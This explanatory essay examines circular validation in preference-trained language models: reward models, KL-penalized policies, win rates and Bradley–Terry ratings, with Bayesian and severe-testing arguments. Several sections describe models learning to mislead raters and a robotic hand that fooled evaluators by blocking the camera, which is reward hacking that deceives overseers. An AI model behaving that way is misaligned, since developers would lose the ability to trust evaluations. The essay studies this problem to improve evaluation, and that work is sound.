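# Circular validation when preference-trained language models are judged by preference comparisons

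## How preference comparisons train a model and then grade it

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from learning to predict text, but this alone does not make it a good assistant. Developers therefore train it further, often on preference comparisons, in which a person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The model learns from many thousands of these comparisons to produce the sort of answer that raters pick. Developers often grade the trained model the same way. Raters compare its answers with those of a baseline, and its win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

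Preference comparisons are appealing because most of what people ask of a chatbot has no reference answer to check against. But if raters reliably overlook a certain kind of mistake, training on their choices will not remove it and may make it more common, and a test that relies on similar raters will not detect it. Circular validation means testing a model with a signal that has the same source, and therefore the same errors, as the signal used to train it.

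In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI used preference comparisons both to train and to evaluate a model that summarized Reddit posts. Hired raters read a post and two candidate summaries and chose the better one. The team trained one model to predict about 65,000 of these choices, then trained a second to write summaries that the first would score highly. Raters compared the second model's summaries with those written by the people who posted, and preferred the model's 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%.

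Some of that margin came from length, because the trained models had learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for this lowered their win rates by about 5%, though a larger version of the model still won about 65% of the time after the correction. Length therefore didn't fully explain the raters' preference. Concluding that the summaries were better still requires trusting the raters, whose choices were also used to train the models.

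### From a choice to a reward

A choice between two answers is not yet a number, and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that does the training, needs one. The usual bridge is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every item in a contest has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and the chance that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the form that language-model developers use, which rewrites each strength as $e^{r}$:

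$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$$

The score $r$ is the reward. A reward model is a language model with a new output layer that returns this one number for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Developers fit it by minimizing, over all the comparisons they have collected, the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

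where $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose, $y_r$ is the one the rater rejected, and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters.

If a reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, the model predicts that raters will pick A in about 69 comparisons out of 100. If a rater picks A, the loss is $-\ln 0.69$, or 0.37. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.17, and the next update moves the two scores closer together. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would have led to the same prediction, because only the difference counts. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

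Comparisons cost money, so developers try to get many from each rating task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how raters for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, ranked between four and nine answers at once. Nine answers yield 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt together.

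The Bradley–Terry formula makes the strong assumption that raters' preferences fit on a single scale. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give an example in *Preference learning made easy*. If raters prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, then under Bradley–Terry they must prefer A to C with probability 0.778, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 ≈ 3.5). Real raters may prefer A to C at a different rate. They may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce.

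It matters more for circular validation, though, that no term in the loss depends on whether the rater chose well. If raters favour confident answers regardless of their accuracy, a reward model lowers its loss by favouring them too. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, accordingly treat reward models as a target for optimization and not as an accurate picture of human values. They find that the practice assumes, among other things, that all preferences can be measured and that a higher measured reward corresponds to better behaviour.

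### From a reward to a new model

The model that writes the answers is the policy, which one can think of as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Reinforcement learning shifts this distribution towards answers with high rewards. Left to itself it would shift a long way, into kinds of text that the reward model never saw in training, so developers subtract a penalty for distance. In the version of Stiennon and colleagues, the policy $\pi$ maximizes the average of

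$$R(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the policy after supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and before reinforcement learning. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made answer A twenty times as likely as it was at the start, the log ratio is about 3, the penalty is 0.3, and A's score falls from 1.2 to 0.9. The penalty keeps the policy near familiar text and also discourages it from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

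A reward model can also improve answers without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy produces N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), the experimenters used their trained reward models to choose among eight answers to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, then scored the choices with two other, publicly available reward models. Best-of-N can also supply training data. *Command A* (2025), a report on a Cohere model, describes how developers collected answers in many languages from several specialist models, kept the answer that their internal reward models scored highest, and trained on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons.

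Preference training is now used alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. The open Tülu 3 recipe of late 2024 used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 checkable prompts. DeepSeek reversed the emphasis with R1, training it at length on checkable reasoning problems first and adding preference reward models in the last stage. Several 2026 recipes, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, train separate specialist models by reinforcement learning and then distil them into one. Lambert says preference training now mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

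A single task can use both kinds of reward. Cohere's developers rewarded code by the share of unit tests it passed, with 1.0 for a perfect result and −1.0 for an answer containing no valid code, and used preference pairs for style, documentation and formatting. The check on the code's correctness therefore didn't depend on raters' preferences. For general instruction-following, which had no such check, the developers trained both Command A and its reward model on the same preference samples. In further rounds, they had the latest model write answers, scored them with the reward model and retrained on the results.

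### From a choice to a grade

The win rate has a formula of its own, and its ingredients are familiar from training. Zhang and Ranganath define it for a policy $\pi$ against a baseline $\pi_0$, which they call the anchor:

$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

In practice, an evaluator draws a prompt, draws one answer from each model, asks a rater which answer is better, and counts the wins. The evaluator can choose the prompts and the baseline, but the probability inside the brackets comes from the rater.

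A higher average reward usually goes with a higher win rate, but policies with the same average reward can have different win rates. Under Bradley–Terry, a policy whose rewards exceed the baseline's by 0.8 on every prompt wins 69% of comparisons. A policy that gains 4 points on one prompt in five and nothing on the rest has the same average advantage but wins only about 60%, because a win counts the same whatever its margin.

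The baseline matters just as much. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with a helpful prefix in its prompt 71% of the time. For their main comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues chose a baseline that performed near the middle of the range. Others compare the policy with the model it was trained from, which isolates the effect of training. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four model judges and three human annotators compared a policy's answers before and after reinforcement learning, and the annotators did not know which answer was which.

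A model's win rate also depends on how ties are counted. If a model wins 45 of 100 comparisons, loses 25 and ties 30, its win rate is 60% when a tie counts as half a win, 64% when ties are dropped and 45% when only outright wins count. The choice matters because ties are common. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that they made up 20.4% of nearly 1.4 million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three Arena datasets in which 30–40% of votes were draws. Ratings that ignored draws predicted later outcomes, including draws, 1–3% better in relative terms than ratings that counted them. Draws were more frequent on very easy questions, but hardly more frequent when the two models had similar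 ratings. Ties may well depend more on the question than on the models, though this explanation is less secure than the gain in prediction because the difficulty labels came from GPT-4.1.

With more than two models, evaluators want a ranking, and here Bradley–Terry returns. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, fit one coefficient $\xi$ to each model, so that model $m$ beats model $m'$ with probability $\sigma(\xi_m - \xi_{m'})$. For a clear win, the loss they minimize has the same form as the reward-model loss above. The difference is that a reward model scores each answer, whereas a leaderboard has a single score for everything a model writes. A change of units then produces the familiar four-digit ratings. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, who studied the French government's arena Compar:IA, use

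$$\text{rating} = 1000 + \frac{400\,\beta_m}{\ln 10}$$

where $\beta_m$ is the model's coefficient (it has nothing to do with the KL penalty). A gap of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning. A gap of 100 points means odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% win rate. As Zilinskas and colleagues stress, such a ranking measures preference and does not directly measure factual accuracy.

### Target, judgement and training reward

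*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives separate symbols to three things that are often conflated as "quality". $R^*$ is what the developers truly want, such as a correct program. Establishing it typically takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the rater's judgement. It usually comes from one person in a hurry, who may miss a subtle error or prefer an answer because it is assertive or long. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the training reward, a cheap automatic substitute for the rater, and most often a reward model. It inherits the weaknesses of $R^{\text{human}}$ and can add some of its own because it imitates the rater imperfectly.

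In the Reddit case, $R^*$ was the researchers' own judgement of how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who had not read it. $R^{\text{human}}$ was the hired rater's pick, and $R^{\text{train}}$ was the reward model's score. Stiennon and colleagues knew that the first two could differ. In a similar earlier project, raters had favoured summaries that copied heavily from the source. They liked the resulting model's summaries, but that project's researchers thought them fairly poor. So the team wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring agreement. The raters ended up agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This is good evidence that the raters had learned the researchers' standard, but it cannot reveal a mistake that both groups overlook.

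A win rate from human raters measures $R^{\text{human}}$, and a win rate from a reward model measures something close to $R^{\text{train}}$. How well either measures $R^*$ depends on which errors the evaluator shares with the training reward. In the earlier example, answers A and B had rewards of 1.2 and 0.4. If A is fluent but contains a false claim that raters seldom catch, human raters share the training reward's error. Best-of-N keeps A, reinforcement learning makes answers like it more frequent, and new raters with the same habits count those answers as wins. If A instead owes its score to a stock phrase that the reward model overvalues and people find irritating, human raters don't share the error, and the first few to compare A with B will mark A down.

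## Why a win under the training signal is weak evidence of alignment

Here, a model is aligned if it does what its developers want, and training succeeds if it brings the policy closer to the target, $R^*$. Developers often present a high win rate as evidence of success. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give the basic reason for caution in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though they are discussing reward models. Developers can seldom check a reward model directly, because they have no true reward to compare it with. Instead, they train a policy on it and ask people to judge the policy's answers. But the reward model was also trained on human approval, so failures in training and evaluation will be correlated.

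The same reasoning extends to the policy itself:

1. Training makes the policy more likely to give answers that the training reward scores highly, whether or not they deserve the score.
2. The training reward overrates some answers, because the raters behind it overrated answers like them.
3. The people or models that later judge the policy overrate many of the same answers.
4. A policy can gain enough from such answers to win most comparisons without improving on the target.
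5. A result that is nearly as likely without an improvement as with one is weak evidence of an improvement.
6. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence that the policy has improved on the target.

Good evidence shows that raters overrate some answers. Casper and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues (2022), whose evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries even with unlimited time, and Perry and colleagues (2022), who found that people overlook security vulnerabilities introduced by AI coding assistants. Such mistakes may not cancel out across raters. For example, when raters must choose text that satisfies certain constraints, many may prefer evasive answers. Casper and colleagues think better methods could ease some of these problems, such as carelessness. They regard others as fundamental to training on human feedback, including people's inability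 to judge difficult work and their susceptibility to being misled.

The most doubtful premise is that a model can win most comparisons through overrated answers alone. This happened in a 2017 experiment by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, which Casper and colleagues describe. People judged a robotic hand's attempts to grasp an object from flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of reaching for the object, and the two looked alike on screen. New raters watching the same images would presumably have preferred this hand to an untrained one. Language models are seldom such a clear case, because they usually get better in some respects and learn to exploit raters in others. The share of a win that comes from each will vary from task to task.

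### Three explanations for the same win

Suppose that a newly trained model has a high win rate against the model it started from. Under hypothesis A, it improved on the target. Under hypothesis B, it improved only in what raters reward. Under hypothesis C, training failed and it improved in neither respect. If $W$ stands for the high win rate, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of A after the result:

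$$P(A \mid W) = \frac{P(A)\,P(W \mid A)}{P(A)\,P(W \mid A) + P(B)\,P(W \mid B) + P(C)\,P(W \mid C)}$$

Suppose the developer initially assigns a probability of 0.4 to A (the model has improved on the target), 0.4 to B (it has only learned to please raters) and 0.2 to C (its training failed). The chance of a high win rate is 0.9 under A, 0.8 under B and 0.05 under C. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works the same way with others. After a high win rate, the probability of A becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.32 + 0.01), or about 0.52.

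| Hypothesis | Before the win | Chance of a high win rate | After the win | Chance of passing an independent test | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: improved on the target | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| B: improved only in what raters reward | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| C: training failed | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The win nearly rules out failed training (C), which makes both A and B more probable. But it barely separates A from B, whose odds move only from even to 1.125 to 1.

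A developer with more faith in the raters might start with 0.7 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C. The same win would raise A to 0.88, but it would raise the odds of A against B only from 7 to about 7.9. Nearly all of the developer's confidence that the model hasn't merely learned to please raters would come from the starting probabilities.

A test that doesn't depend on these raters, such as running the model's code or having specialists check its claims against sources, gives stronger evidence. If the model would pass with probability 0.9 under A and 0.2 under B or C, a pass raises the probability of A from 0.52 to 0.83. A failure lowers it to 0.12 and raises the probability of B to 0.85. A pass is 4.5 times as likely under A as under B, and it would take thirteen high win rates, each counted as independent evidence, to shift the odds of A over B as far.

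But thirteen win rates from the same pool of raters would not be independent. Once a large comparison has established that these raters prefer the model, a repeat will almost certainly agree, whether A or B is true. More comparisons reduce only random error. A 60% win rate from 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which falls to about 0.15 with 100,000. The developer then knows precisely how often these raters prefer the model, but B explains the result as well as it did before.

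The most important number is the 0.8 chance that a model that only looks better to raters will still win. If new evaluators catch most of what the training raters overlooked, that chance might fall to 0.3, and the same high win rate would raise A to 0.73. Developers have to estimate this chance from other evidence, because a high win rate is compatible with any value of it.

### Severe tests

One can reach much the same conclusion without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that data support a hypothesis only if it has passed a severe test. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) defines this as a test in which the hypothesis agrees with the data and would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. In the example above, a model whose training failed would fall short of a high win rate 95% of the time. A model that had only learned to please raters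 would fall short 20% of the time, but it would fail the independent test 80% of the time. The win rate is therefore a severe test of whether training failed, but only a weak test of whether the model merely learned to please raters.

Mayo also describes a fallacy that is easy to commit with win rates, which she calls non-exhaustive contrastivism. It means accepting a hypothesis because one rival fits the data much worse, even though other rivals remain. For example, seeing one white swan rules out the hypothesis that all swans are black. The hypothesis that 90% of swans are white fits infinitely better than that rival, but one white swan does almost nothing to rule out 30% or 60%. A developer who compares only A and C makes the same mistake by accepting A because a high win rate is 18 times as likely under A as under C. The usual baseline, the model's own untrained version, encourages this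 mistake because the alternative that comes to mind when the trained model wins is that training did nothing.

Mayo mainly criticizes the Bayes factor test, which measures evidence by the ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses. She objects that the ratio ignores how investigators obtained their result. Suppose that a developer trains twenty versions of a model and reports only the best win rate. If training failed in all twenty and each still has an independent 5% chance of a high win rate, the chance of at least one high win rate is 64%. If we replace 0.05 with 0.64 and assume that the best version would almost certainly win under A and B, the reported win lowers the probability of C only from 0.20 to 0.14, so it is no longer strong evidence against C.

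Some defenders of Bayes factors, including van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, accept that their measure is insensitive to how a test was run. A Bayesian can still meet much of Mayo's objection by listing every serious rival and using the probability of the reported result under the procedure the developer actually followed. Mayo herself says that omitting rivals is a problem for Bayes factor tests, not for Bayesian inference in general. Her deeper disagreement with Bayesians is in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), where she argues that a claim can be probable and still be terribly tested by the data at hand. The developer who trusted the raters, for example, gives a probability of 0.88 to a claim that the win rate has hardly tested.

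### A successful prediction can still be a weak test

Philosophers of science have long disputed whether evidence counts for less when someone built a theory to fit it. They contrast accommodation, in which a theory fits facts already known, with prediction. Scerri and Worrall (2001) argue in *Prediction and the Periodic Table* that what matters is whether anyone used the fact to fix some detail of the theory, not when the fact was discovered. For example, planets sometimes appear to stop and move backwards across the sky. Ptolemy's theory reproduced this only after astronomers used the observations to set the speeds of its circles. In Copernicus's theory, it follows from the fact that we watch the planets from a moving Earth. This familiar observation therefore strongly supports Copernicus's theory and gives Ptolemy's little or no support.

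A fact used to build a theory can still support part of it. Physicists can use the wave theory of light to calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the spacing of the bright and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. Scerri and Worrall say that, for someone who accepts the wave theory, these measurements are conclusive grounds for the calculated wavelength but no extra reason to accept the theory. Preference data are similarly conditional evidence. If raters' choices track the target, the comparisons indicate which answers are good and a win indicates that the model has improved, but neither is a reason to believe that the choices track the target.

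Mayo disagrees with Worrall about whether reusing evidence is a fault in itself. *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (Mayo, 1996) compares two responses to the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. Within a day, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility, all after the first news reports, and few people took them seriously. Investigators also worked backwards from known evidence. They used an identification number on a piece of mangled steel to find the man who had rented the van, and this inference was sound because the number would have been unlikely to lead to him if he had not rented it. On Mayo's view, reuse is objectionable only when it makes the test unreliable. A developer who wants answers in French, and hires raters who read French, can use the same raters for training and testing without much risk, because a model that still answers in English will lose.

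Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains that because data contain random error, a theory that fits them too closely has probably fitted some of the error too. Success on new data is reassuring because the same random errors are unlikely to recur.

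The parallel with win rates fails here because the comparisons behind a win rate are usually new. Nobody used them in training or knew how they would turn out, so a win is a real predictive success. It is also not a sign of overfitting. If raters consistently prefer confident answers, whether or not they are true, a policy that has learned this preference will keep winning on new prompts and with new raters of the same kind. Similarly, a cook who sets an oven with a thermometer that reads ten degrees high, and later checks the oven with the same thermometer, gets a new reading with the same error.

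Severity describes this case better than novelty, since Mayo allows that a test can be novel without being severe. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2021) argues that new data even have a drawback, since people are more likely to manipulate or fabricate data that a theory predicts than data that it accommodates. In preference training, developers collect the first comparisons before they have a finished model to promote. By the time of the evaluation they have one, and they still choose the prompts, the baseline and how to treat ties.

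### Where fresh data does help

Test-set leakage is a more familiar way for an AI evaluation to go wrong. Test questions end up in the training data, and the model scores well by recalling the answers. New questions of the same kind and difficulty fix this, because the model cannot have memorized them.

Neuroscientists have a similar problem that they call double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) define it as using the same data both to choose what to analyse and to analyse it, when the result is not statistically independent of how the choice was made. They examined all 134 functional brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them (42%). Another 20 gave too little information to judge.

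They demonstrated the effect with scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the scans to select the voxels, small units of brain volume, that responded differently between conditions, then trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the rest. The classifier seemed to identify both the kind of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they selected voxels without using the test scans, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the kind of object, which was still significant.

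Independent data thus separated a real effect from a spurious one, because the chance fluctuations that had made some voxels look informative did not recur in the other scans. But another 10,000 comparisons from similar raters would reproduce any advantage that a policy had gained by exploiting raters' habits, because those habits do recur. Both kinds of circularity make a result look better than it is, but neither proves it wrong. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all 57 papers were mistaken in their main claims, and some models with circular win rates have surely improved on the target.

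### What training and testing can share

How circular a win rate is depends on what its evaluation shares with training. Casper and colleagues discuss most of the errors in the table below, but not those of model judges (language models that make the comparisons in place of people).

| Shared component | Error it can carry into both | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Gaps in knowledge, tastes and opinions | Raters who don't know the subject prefer a confident wrong answer both times |
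| Instructions | A rule with an unwanted side effect | Raters asked to avoid harm favour evasive answers with little content |
| Interface and time limits | Faults that the screen hides or that take too long to find | Raters read a program but cannot run it |
| Prompts | Situations that never come up | Neither set contains long conversations, so nobody sees the model contradict itself |
| Reward model | Mistakes in imitating raters, added to the raters' own | A stock phrase earns a high score in training and again in testing |
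| Judge model | The judge's own preferences | A judge that favours long answers labels the training pairs and later grades the result |

Replacing one part of the comparison process leaves errors from the other parts in place. New raters using the same instructions and interface will catch mistakes the first raters made through ignorance, but not mistakes that nobody could see. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT raters partly because they agreed with the researchers' judgements, so new raters who pass the same screening test are likely to share some of the researchers' blind spots. The wording of the instructions may also have large, unmeasured effects on raters' choices. In 2023, Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on this.

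An evaluation can share an error with training even if it shares none of these components. Two groups of raters who work for different companies in different countries may believe the same popular misconception. For safety in general, Casper and colleagues recommend combining several measures whose failures are uncorrelated. They concede that such measures may be hard to find, because many of the weaknesses of human feedback also affect other methods. A developer who lists the shared components will find the most likely sources of shared error, but finding none doesn't prove that the evaluation is independent.

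### Whether evaluation also changes the target

So far the argument has assumed that developers know what they want and that raters sometimes misjudge it. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) makes the stronger claim that AI benchmarks also gradually change the target. Researchers devise a test for an ability such as reasoning, treat success on the test as the ability, and favour designs that score well. Eventually the field uses "reasoning" to mean whatever the test measures. Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from test-set leakage and from Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it but the target stays the same.

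Kalaitzidis does not discuss win rates, but a similar claim can be made about them. Developers who have spent years choosing between models by win rate might come to use "helpful" to mean whatever raters choose, so that $R^*$ drifts towards $R^{\text{human}}$. Anyone who then compared the two would find little difference.

The evidence for such a drift is thin. Kalaitzidis works through one case, a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn autonomously. The proposal draws on theories on which learning requires continual feedback from an environment. One of its measures of success would be the number of attempts a system needs to learn a task, and Kalaitzidis argues that a system with no such feedback could do well on that measure. If so, the proposal's test doesn't fit its definition. Showing that tests had changed the definition would require a history of how researchers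 used the term before and after the tests became popular. Kalaitzidis does say it would count against his method if standard benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions at least as well as his own criteria do. But that result would only compare two ways of designing tests, and wouldn't settle the historical claim.

Work on preference training offers some evidence that researchers have not completely redefined quality as whatever raters prefer. In the project that preceded the Reddit study, researchers thought poorly of summaries that their raters had liked, and Stiennon and colleagues later corrected their win rates for length. If raters' choices had become the definition of a good summary, the researchers would have had no reason to dislike those summaries or correct the win rates. A partial drift toward that definition is more plausible for qualities such as tone, where developers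 have no outside standard to help them notice it.

The stronger claim also undermines itself if taken far enough. If the target became identical to what raters choose, hypothesis B would turn into hypothesis A, and a win rate would be a sound measure of the new target. Calling this outcome a trap requires judging it by the old target. Kalaitzidis in effect does this by asking researchers to specify the ability they claim before they design a test, and then to check whether a system without that ability could pass. Developers could similarly write down what they count as a good answer before they collect any comparisons, and later check the winning answers against that description.

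## The case that win rate is the right measure

The argument against win rates assumes that developers have some target other than what raters choose. Someone who rejects that assumption can argue that developers who train a model on preferences want people to prefer its answers, so they should measure how often people do. Zhang and Ranganath give the most rigorous support for this view, proving that if an evaluator has nothing but preference comparisons, the only measure that respects them is a form of win rate.

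### What preference data contain

Most machine learning starts from examples of what the developers want. A translation model, for example, learns from good translations. Preference data may contain no good answers, because a rater only marks the better of two, and both may be poor. It is therefore not obvious what it means for a model to learn well from preference data.

Zhang and Ranganath begin with the process that generates the data, which they call the sampling distribution. It consists of a distribution of prompts $p(x)$, a distribution of answers for each of two competitors, $p(y_0 \mid x)$ and $p(y_1 \mid x)$, and the probability $p(\ell = 1 \mid x, y_0, y_1)$ that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$. The competitors may be the same model sampled twice. Developers can influence the raters' preferences only through the conditions under which they collect the comparisons.

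An evaluation is then a function $\phi$ that takes a model, a baseline, the prompts and the raters' probabilities, and returns a number. Zhang and Ranganath impose two conditions on it. Preference-consistency concerns the simplest possible case, with a single prompt $x'$, a model that always answers $y'$ and a baseline that always answers $y_0'$. There the score must be

$$\phi = h\big(p(\ell = 1 \mid x', y_0', y')\big)$$

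for some strictly increasing function $h$. The score needn't equal the raters' probability of preferring the model's answer, but it must rise whenever that probability rises.

Prevalence-consistency concerns mixtures. If a model behaves like model 1 with probability $a$ and like model 2 with probability $1-a$, its score must be $a\phi_1 + (1-a)\phi_2$. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and mixtures of baselines, so each comparison counts in proportion to how often it would come up. Zhang and Ranganath show that a measure meets both conditions if and only if it has the form

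$$\phi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

With $h(p) = p$, this is the ordinary win rate. They call the other versions h-win rates.

The proof starts by treating any model with a finite set of answers as a mixture of models that each give a single answer, and splitting the prompts and the baseline in the same way. Prevalence-consistency then makes the score a weighted sum with one term for each combination of prompt, answer and baseline answer, weighted by the product of their probabilities. Preference-consistency requires each term to be $h$ of the raters' probability, and adding the weighted terms gives the formula. Conversely, any average of this kind meets both conditions.

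Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject one of the conditions, and prevalence-consistency is the easier one to doubt. It requires the score to be an average, which rules out judging a model by its result on its worst prompt. It also rules out a bonus for variety, since a model that alternates between two equally popular poems cannot score higher than one that always writes the same one.

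### When a condition fails

Suppose that users send only two prompts. Eighty percent ask for a recipe and 20% ask for a poem, and the baseline has one fixed answer to each. Models M and N beat it at these invented rates:

| Model | Wins on the recipe | Wins on the poem | Win rate | Average with prompts weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 70% | 30% | 62% | 50% |
| N | 50% | 90% | 58% | 70% |

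Weighting the prompts equally breaks prevalence-consistency and makes N look better, although M wins more often on what users actually ask.

The same condition applies to how often a model gives each answer. M's win rate on the recipe is 70% because it writes a clear version three times in four and a muddled version otherwise. The clear version beats the baseline 90% of the time, and the muddled one 10% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at the clear version would put M's win rate at 90%. With ranking accuracy, another common measure, an evaluator checks whether a model gives the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the other one. A model that wrote the clear recipe 3% of the time, the muddled one 1% of the time and gibberish otherwise would rank the pair correctly but lose almost every comparison. Zhang and Ranganath use a similar example to argue against DPO, the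 method that trains directly on comparisons, because its training loss can improve while the win rate falls. They recommend choosing among versions of a DPO model by win rate.

Violating preference-consistency is a cruder error. If an evaluator scored recipes by length and the muddled recipe was longer, a model that always wrote the muddled recipe would score highest despite losing nine comparisons in ten.

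But the conditions do not specify $h$, and the choice of $h$ can reverse a ranking. With $h(p) = \log p$, which heavily penalizes answers that almost never win, M scores −0.76 and N scores −0.58, so N is now ahead. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, every choice of $h$ and every baseline gives the same ideal model, which always gives an answer with the highest reward. But M, N and the models that developers compare in practice are not ideal.

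"The only evaluation" also leaves the choice of baseline open, and a different baseline can change which model ranks higher. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, had model judges compare 22 models on 750 prompts, using each model in turn as the baseline. With one of the judges, DeepSeek-V3, the correlation between the resulting ranking and Chatbot Arena's human ranking varied from 0.32 to 0.58. The worst baseline was the strongest model, o3. It beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others differed. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a similar test with 20 baselines, in which only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

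### Fresh comparisons as a held-out test

If the target is what these raters prefer on prompts like these, $R^*$ and $R^{\text{human}}$ are the same. Raters' tastes then can't be an error that training and testing share, and fresh comparisons are an ordinary held-out test. A company that trains a spam filter on messages its users marked as spam will test it on other messages they marked. Nobody calls this circular, because the filter is meant to block what the users want blocked.

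Hypotheses A (the model improved on the target) and B (it improved only in what raters reward) from the earlier calculation now describe the same outcome. Their combined starting probability is 0.8, and a high win rate raises it to 0.99.

A model can still fail the test, for instance by overusing a stock phrase that only the reward model likes. The test works only if developers keep its comparisons out of training and out of the choice between versions. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies this kind of separation to best-of-N sampling. It estimates the win rate and fits its models of the raters' choices on data separate from the evaluation data. The method doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption, as long as the data cover the pairs of answers that matter.

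### What the proof takes for granted

Zhang and Ranganath take the raters' probabilities as given, so their proof would also hold for raters who knew nothing about the subject or who always preferred the false answer. If raters always preferred the false answer, the measure would correctly identify the model they liked best, but that model would be the least truthful. The proof also applies only to an evaluator with no other information, and developers usually have some, such as the knowledge that a certain answer is false. Zhang and Ranganath classify measures that use such knowledge as relying on assumptions from outside the data, but they don't give this as a reason to reject those measures.

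The argument that win rate is the right measure because it is the only one grounded in preference data therefore also assumes that preference is the target. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this kind of view preferentist and reject it. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that those preferences change with context. They would align a general-purpose assistant with the standards that the people it affects agree a good assistant should meet.

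Welfare economists have had a similar dispute about whether being better off consists in getting what one prefers. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, say it does not, since false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. They still regard preferences as good evidence of welfare when people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do so. Sarch (2015) replies that economists have not yet shown that such preferences are reliable enough. Hired raters fit these conditions less well than shoppers do, because they usually judge answers to somebody else's question.

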